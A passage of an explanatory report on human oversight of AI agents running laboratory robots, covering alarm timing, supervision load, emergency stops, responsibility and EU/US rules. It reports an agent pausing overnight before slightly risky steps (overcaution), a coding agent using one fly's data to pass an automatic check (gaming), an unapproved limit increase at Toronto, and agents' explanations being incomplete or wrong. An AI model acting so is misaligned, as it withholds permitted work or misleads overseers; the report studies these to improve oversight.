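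Information about the current step of an experiment may also make monitoring more accurate. *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) gave a video model the safety rules for each step of a molecular biology protocol, which reduced the model's "missing rate" from 65 to 34 percent. That rate is still too high for a laboratory to rely on the model alone.

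### How long a person needs to take over

Even a genuine alarm is useful only if the person can act before the harm occurs:

t_notice + t_connect + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

The times below are illustrative guesses, in minutes, for a supervisor woken at home and for one already working near the equipment.

| Step | Woken at home | Awake nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 3 | 0.5 |
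| Connect to cameras and logs | 4 | 0.5 |
| Understand what happened | 10 | 2 |
| Decide what to do | 5 | 1 |
| Act | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 25 | 4.5 |

Consider a slow process first. An incubator's heater fails at night, with cell cultures at 37 °C and the room at 20 °C. If the temperature difference decays with a time constant of six hours, and the cultures can tolerate 33 °C, the time available is:

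6 × ln(17 / 13) = 1.6 hours, or about 97 minutes

The woken supervisor can wait half an hour for the grogginess to clear and still finish in 55 minutes. But if someone who lives 40 minutes away has to move the plates by hand, there are only two minutes to spare.

The closed vessel of acetone allows much less time. Suppose its heater sticks on at 100 watts when the contents have reached the 75 °C limit. On the earlier heating model, the pressure will reach the vessel's limit, at 87 °C, in a little over five minutes. The supervisor nearby would have about 40 seconds to spare, and the one at home would be 20 minutes late. A remote "off" command might also fail if the heater's switch has jammed. This fault needs an automatic cut-out, and the alarm is there to tell people that the cut-out has operated.

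An alarm at 65 °C would give people about eight and a half minutes. But if normal runs also pass through 65 °C, each of them would set off a false alarm. The software could instead compare the temperature with its expected course and raise the alarm when the two diverge.

A laboratory should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. If the supervisor answers within ten minutes on nine nights out of ten, the system needs to call somebody else on the tenth. Unannounced drills would show how long people take to respond. The most useful drills would run from the alarm until the supervisor has taken control, because a supervisor may answer the phone promptly and then spend 15 minutes trying to log in.

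### How many platforms one person can supervise

Alarms also let one person look after several robotic platforms. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers developed a simple formula for this in the early 2000s, when they were studying remotely operated robots:

number of platforms = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a platform can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. If each platform can run alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can supervise six, because the 50 minutes are enough to attend to the other five.

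This schedule leaves no slack, and it works only if the platforms need help one after another. Real faults overlap. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives these results:

- With six platforms, 72 percent of faults occur while the person is already busy, and the average wait for help is 14 minutes.
- With three platforms, 32 percent do, and the average wait is just under 4 minutes.

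The person can therefore manage six platforms if a delay won't harm the samples, but should probably manage no more than three if a 15-minute delay could ruin them.

Failures with a shared cause are worse, because a power dip, a network failure or a faulty software update can stop all six platforms at once, and the supervisor would not reach the last one for 50 minutes. The supervisor needs to know beforehand which platform to attend to first, and the others need to remain safe unattended.

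False alarms use up the same person's time. If each platform produces 24 a night and each alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, the alarms from ten platforms will fill the eight-hour shift even if nothing breaks.

A long quiet period is also a poor estimate of neglect time. The Toronto researcher sent no message for 8 hours 27 minutes. Using that as the neglect time, with 15 minutes per interaction, the formula would allow 34 platforms. But the fact that one run happened to go that long without human input doesn't show how long a run could safely continue after a fault.

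### Why recovery needs a physical diagnosis

Supervisors would get fewer calls if agents could correct faults themselves. At Genentech, Claude recovered without help when the liquid handler failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, according to noze. Retrying can work for such errors, but with the bubbles in the protein sample, each retry in the same well stirred up more foam.

Foam also makes other errors more likely. Bubbles change the volume the pipette draws up, cause false readings from the sensors that find the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. An agent that sees only error codes could mistake this for three separate faults and adjust three settings, when it only needs to leave the well alone.

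A failed retry is evidence about the cause of an error. Suppose an error is due to a passing glitch half the time, which a retry clears 90 percent of the time, and to foam the other half, which a retry clears 10 percent of the time. The first retry has a 50 percent chance of success. If it fails, the probability that foam is the cause rises to 90 percent, and a second retry has only an 18 percent chance of success. The real chance would be lower, because the first attempt produced more foam.

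A sensible rule would let the agent retry once, then require physical evidence, such as a camera image or a pressure trace, before it tries anything else. If the sample is irreplaceable, the agent should have that evidence before even the first retry. After the researchers explained the problem, they saved the remedy in reusable instructions for the agent. Those instructions should help with the next bubble, but not with a fault nobody has explained yet.

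Software checks on the recovery plan might not have helped. Automata's scheduler assesses each recovery that Claude proposes before anything moves, which works well for catching impossible movements. But a retry in a foaming well can consist entirely of permitted commands. To reject that retry, the check would need a rule about foam and a sensor that can detect foam.

A person who takes over faces the same difficulty, and the agent may also have changed the situation. The alarm message should therefore list everything the agent has tried and include the readings and images that an approval prompt should contain.

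### Emergency stops and safe states

When nobody understands a fault, stopping is usually the right response, but there are several ways to stop. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** brings them to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings them to rest and leaves the power on.

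An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which keeps power on until the machine has stopped. After a category 0 stop, a centrifuge rotor spinning at full speed may coast for minutes, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it down.

These categories were written for moving machinery, but a chemical reaction continues after every motor has stopped. Suppose a reaction in the acetone vessel releases 80 watts at 75 °C. The vessel loses 55 watts to the room and a cooling coil removes the other 25, so the temperature stays constant. An emergency stop then cuts power to the cooling pump. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, the vessel will reach 87 °C in just under four minutes, and pressing the button will have caused the overpressure.

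Stopping the stirrer can be dangerous. If a pump keeps adding reagent to an unstirred vessel, the reagent can collect in one place without reacting, and may then react all at once when someone restarts the stirrer. The shutdown sequence should therefore shut off the reagent supply before stopping the stirrer, and nobody should restart the stirrer without considering what has built up.

A safe state is a condition in which equipment and materials can be left without causing harm. It differs from one process to another:

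| Process | Stop | Keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying a plate | Movement | Grip and brakes |
| Reaction that releases heat | Heater and reagent supply | Cooling and stirring |
| qPCR | Heating cycles | Cooling at 4 °C |
| Cell culture | Liquid handling | Incubator heat and gas supply |
| Work with volatile solvents | Heaters and pumps | Ventilation |

The emergency stop may need to cut some circuits and leave others on, and cooling may need a backup supply in case the building loses power. A chemist and an electrical engineer should work this out together before the first run, because neither is likely to know both what the reaction needs and what the emergency stop disconnects.

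A safe state may also last only a limited time. A culture in an incubator eventually needs fresh medium, and an uncovered plate loses water while the robot is stopped. A qPCR sample may keep overnight at 4 °C even though the interrupted reaction no longer gives a usable measurement. The laboratory should record how long each state remains safe and what it preserves, so that the person on call knows whether the problem can wait until morning.

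Stopping a mobile robot where it stands can create a hazard. During a fire, a robot frozen in a doorway could block the way out, so the Chemist Eye system tries to move robots away from exits in an emergency. Freezing them is a reasonable response to a missing lab coat. When the system detects somebody without one, it freezes the robots, plays spoken warnings, and messages staff if the person hasn't put a coat on within ten minutes.

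A stop should work without the agent's cooperation. QuEra reports that the emergency stops in its laser system act at the hardware interface, independently of the model. A watchdog timer can also protect against lost connections. The control software sends the instrument a signal every few seconds, and if the signals cease, the instrument enters its safe state. Releasing the emergency button should allow a restart but not trigger one. A person should inspect the equipment and samples before the agent resumes the run.

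### When nobody answers

QuEra's agent often had the opposite problem. It paused for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. noze, which relays QuEra's case study, quotes the team's view that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". QuEra's own article on the project describes the overnight work but does not mention the pauses.

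During one tuning job, the agent completed 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, or about 23 an hour. At that pace, an eight-hour pause would mean around 180 fewer experiments. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* accepts this loss because an approval requirement that lapsed overnight would provide little control.

A laboratory can set an agent to wait, continue or move to a safe state by default when its question goes unanswered. Waiting suited QuEra fairly well because an idle laser spoils nothing. It suits chemistry much less, because the contents of a heated flask keep reacting while the agent waits for a reply, and the experiment can end up running with nobody in charge.

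Continuing without a reply makes sense if the action is easy to reverse and a separate check can detect a bad result, as with most of QuEra's laser settings. But this treats a missing reply as approval, even if the person didn't respond because their phone battery was flat. Laboratories should rule it out for steps that could hurt someone or use up an irreplaceable sample.

Moving to a safe state is the best default for most physical processes that can't simply wait. It has a cost too, since stopping may waste reagents or end the experiment, so the software should allow some time for a reply. The longest it can wait is:

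t_wait = t_harm − t_safe − margin

In the incubator example, harm begins after 97 minutes. If a robot needs 20 minutes to move the plates to a spare incubator and the laboratory wants a 15-minute margin, the system can wait 62 minutes for an answer. The acetone vessel with the jammed heater leaves no useful time to wait, so the cut-out should act at once and the system should send the message afterwards.

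The agent could also set the doubtful action aside and continue with actions that are already approved. QuEra's agent might have spent the night testing settings well within its limits and left its question for the morning. This would avoid much of the lost time without giving the agent more authority, as long as the later experiments don't depend on the answer.

A laboratory can test its default response to an unanswered approval request by running a harmless campaign with water or dye, having the agent ask for approval, and deliberately not replying. The test should continue until morning, because a system that reaches its safe state at midnight may still run out of coolant, restart after a software update or send the same alarm dozens of times before anyone arrives.

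## Who is responsible when authority is delegated

Suppose an agent ruins an irreplaceable protein sample by repeatedly retrying in a foaming well while the researcher on call is asleep. The laboratory will want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean three things.

- **Cause** covers whatever produced the loss or made it more likely. Here that includes the agent's retries, the absence of any limit on retries and the decision to run the sample at night.
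- **Answerability** is the duty to explain the loss and put things right.
- **Legal liability** means that a court or regulator can make somebody pay for the loss or punish them for it.

The agent caused the loss, but it has no money, job or legal standing, so it can't be answerable or liable. The head of the laboratory may be answerable even without having touched the equipment. There may be no legal liability, because a laboratory that destroys its own sample has usually harmed only itself.

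### The moral crumple zone

An operator with limited control over an automated system can still be held responsible for what it does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and so protect the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

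In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver contributed to the death, but an operator who deserves some blame can still receive more than their share.

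Sometimes the blame falls mainly on the manufacturer rather than the operator, as it did after the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. By that reasoning, a researcher who receives an alarm they can't interpret may be more likely to be blamed than one who receives no alarm.

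Elish chose a few famous accidents and wrote about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The cases show that blame can be misplaced in this way, but not how often this happens.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Data & Society, the research institute where Elish worked, published a study in July 2026 of what supervisors need if their control is to be real. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give four conditions:

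1. **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
2. **Observation:** the supervisor can see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its results.
3. **Control:** the supervisor can restrict the agent's tools, data and actions.
4. **Timely intervention:** the supervisor can step in before a failure does serious harm.

Passi and Singh argue that developers focus on ways for people to intervene because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is little help unless people have enough information to decide when to press it.

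The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing coding agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average the speed of each fly and then of the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

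Another error was harder to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph may still look plausible. The lead researcher began checking such analyses by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. This catches some errors quickly but would probably miss a shift of one frame.

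Reading everything an agent produces is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

For autonomous laboratories, the main weakness of this evidence is that the agents ran analyses, not instruments. A scientist can repeat a faulty analysis but can't recover a used-up sample. The team also reviewed finished runs instead of watching continuously, so the fieldwork is more informative about reviewing a run afterward than about intervening in time. The four conditions are plausible and fit the experiments on monitoring and approval, but the study did not measure whether supervisors who meet all four catch more failures.

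### The overnight run

In the foaming sample case, the researcher on call would need to know that the agent can mistake foam for a software fault. The AI developer or another laboratory may have seen this mistake before, but the researcher won't know about it unless somebody tells them.

The researcher would also need a picture of the well, because an error message wouldn't show the foam. To control the run, they would need a working remote stop and the authority to use it without first calling the head of the laboratory.

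Timing is the hardest condition to meet. If the agent retries every two minutes and the researcher needs 25 minutes to respond from home, the agent will have retried about 12 times by then. Greater diligence by the researcher would barely reduce that number, but a limit of one retry could have prevented the damage.

If the laboratory provided no camera and set no limit on retries, the researcher is hard to blame, even though they were on the rota. They would be easier to blame if they had raised a retry limit that evening or muted the alarm.

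All four conditions have to hold on the same night. If each holds on nine nights in ten, independently of the others, all four hold on only about two nights in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### European rules on AI and machinery

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight that does not apply yet and will cover few laboratory agents. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, though they will also need evidence and time to check. The article does not require the overseer to be in the building.

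In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only chooses the next recipe would probably fall outside the definition, while one that decides whether a robot arm may move near a person could fall within it.

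Splitting that decision among several agents might not avoid the rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that draft Commission guidelines also classify agents as high-risk if they coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

The AI Act exempts AI that was developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption remains in the amended law, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Recital 25, however, other AI systems used in research are still covered by the Act. An agent built for one laboratory's research may therefore be exempt, while a general-purpose model such as Claude is probably not exempt just because a chemist uses it, although being covered by the Act doesn't make it high-risk. The boundary is unclear, and stakeholders have asked for more guidance, particularly on pre-clinical research, according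 to the EU website Interoperable Europe.

Robotic equipment comes under a different law, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes machinery specially built for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig built for a single project would probably qualify, but a permanently installed commercial robotic arm would not.

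The regulation also treats anyone who builds machinery for their own use as a manufacturer. Machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole can count as one machine. A university that permanently connects a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader may therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, including a risk assessment.

Several of the design requirements bear directly on supervision. Designers must:

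- avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration;
- prevent the machine or its operators from changing safety settings in ways that could create a hazard;
- enable logs of interventions and safety-software versions, available for five years after each software upload;
- for autonomous machinery with software-based safety systems, enable records of safety-related decisions, kept for one year.

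The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to start, or restart after a stoppage, without human intervention if this creates no hazard. It therefore permits unattended runs.

Its strictest assessment category includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed speed limit in a Model Hardware Standard file would probably not fall into that category, even if an AI model helped to write it.

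The July 2026 amendments also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology trade association's statement, welcomes the end of double assessments, which it estimates could cost a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs safety functions once left to mechanical guards or human judgement, and that people can die when it fails. Whether the change weakens protection will depend largely on how closely the new requirements match the old ones and whether they arrive on time.

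### US workplaces and drug manufacturing

The US federal laboratory standard requires employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals at laboratory scale to have a written chemical hygiene plan, appoint a chemical hygiene officer and state which operations need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could include unattended, agent-run reactions among those operations. Separate federal rules generally require workers to cut and lock off a machine's power before servicing it if it could start unexpectedly. These rules matter when somebody reaches in to repair a robot that an agent may restart.

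These rules protect employees, so they may not cover a student who isn't one, and they don't protect the quality of the data.

Drug manufacturers have much stricter record-keeping duties. US good manufacturing practice covers the production and quality testing of medicines, but not early research. If automated equipment performs a significant production step, the batch record must identify the person who checked that step. A second person must review the records of laboratory tests, and the quality unit must review the production records before the company releases the batch. Electronic records need time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries when someone changes them.

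European regulators have considered stricter rules for AI. A draft annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines, published for consultation in July 2025, would have kept language models out of critical manufacturing applications. Cong told GEN that it was still unclear how companies should preserve and report AI's involvement in experiments that support an application for a new medicine.

| Rules | Laboratories covered | Must a supervisor be present? |
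|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Users of high-risk AI, from late 2027 or 2028; AI made solely for research is exempt | No, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Those with robotic machinery, from January 2027; temporary research machinery is excluded | No, if automatic operation creates no hazard |
| US laboratory standard | Employers using hazardous chemicals at laboratory scale | No, but the employer must list operations that need approval |
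| US drug manufacturing rules | Production and quality testing of medicines | No general requirement, but a named person must check significant automated production steps |

A fire code, an insurer or a university's own safety committee may still require someone to attend a particular experiment.

### Records that can settle a dispute

To work out what happened to the foaming sample, an investigator would need seven kinds of record:

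- **Approved limits:** the exact version that a person approved.
- **Commands:** every command that reached an instrument, with its time and sender.
- **Physical measurements:** weights, temperatures, pressure traces and camera images.
- **Software versions:** the model, its instructions, the drivers and the safety checks.
- **Approvals:** who gave each one, and what the screen showed them.
- **Refusals:** what a person or program blocked, and what the agent did next.
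- **Changes to limits:** the old and new values, who made the change and why.

An agent's own transcript is good evidence of what its software sent and received, but it can't replace physical measurements. The transcript may show that the agent sent a command to dispense 50 microlitres of water and received a success code, yet a bubble could have left the well empty. A balance under the plate would show whether the water was dispensed, because 50 microlitres weighs about 50 milligrams. The agent's explanation of its actions is even weaker evidence than the transcript. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

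The history of each limit matters as much as its final value. At Toronto, the injection limit rose without a new approval. Someone reading a record of only the final limit would have had reason to think the researcher had approved it from the start.

Unsynchronised clocks can cause similar confusion. Suppose the supervisor's stop command is timestamped 02:16 and the instrument records its last movement at 02:18. If the two clocks could differ by five minutes, nobody can tell whether the instrument kept moving after the command was sent. Synchronising the clocks before each campaign is an easy way to prevent this.

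The agent should be able to add entries to the record but not alter or delete them. The laboratory should also save the model's inputs and outputs, because the developer may withdraw that version of the model before anyone can repeat the run. One year is probably too short to keep scientific records, since doubts about a result can arise long after publication.

Laboratories in a dispute with a supplier can't rely on the logs that the Machinery Regulation requires to settle it, because those logs exist only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to adopt an agent only if they get access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment.

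Detailed records can also harm a supervisor if they are one-sided. The supervisor would look careless, for example, if a log included every click on "approve" but left out the uninformative prompts the supervisor was responding to.

### Who should carry the duties

When one supervisor is responsible, that person knows they must check the run, and others know whom to call. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, describes the argument that human oversight creates accountability because AI systems have no legal liability of their own. There are precedents for making one person responsible. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and US rules for safety studies of new drugs require a single study director with overall responsibility.

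A study director helps control the study's design, and a pilot has extensive training and direct access to the controls, but a graduate student on call may have none of these. Elish argues that even for pilots, control has shifted to software faster than responsibility has. Making the student responsible for the whole run would mostly settle who is blamed if something goes wrong.

The case for holding the institution mainly responsible is stronger. It decides whether to run experiments at night, how many platforms one person supervises and whether to pay for a second sensor. It also benefits from the extra experiments. But an institution can meet its duty on paper by writing a policy that passes the work back to the supervisor. Small laboratories may also lack the expertise to inspect a supplier's software.

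Equipment makers understand their machines' mechanical hazards and can build in protection that covers every customer. But they usually don't know what a customer will put in the vessel or which other machines the customer will connect. Heavy liability might lead them to block agents from controlling their equipment at all, even where that control would improve safety. In the United States, workers' compensation law usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, which already gives those employees a reason to pursue the equipment maker instead.

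The AI developer may be the only party able to correct a mistake that its model repeats across hundreds of laboratories. If the model keeps mistaking foam for a software fault, warning each supervisor is a poor substitute for fixing the model. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every experiment, and the laboratory may have given the agent bad instructions or removed a safeguard.

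Passi and Singh propose that the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them share responsibility. That matches how these systems work, but each party may then expect another to act. A laboratory can reduce this risk by assigning each duty to one named party with the means to carry it out. The equipment maker could guarantee the arm's force limit, the AI developer could report known failures, and the institution could set the retry limit and provide night staff. The supervisor would then answer for their own decisions, such as ignoring a clear alarm, and the institution would answer for any duty nobody had assigned.

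This division of responsibility wouldn't settle who pays for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. But the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a laboratory couldn't use it to recover the value of a ruined research sample. The laboratory would have to negotiate that protection, and access to the logs needed to prove a claim, in its contracts with the equipment maker and AI developer.
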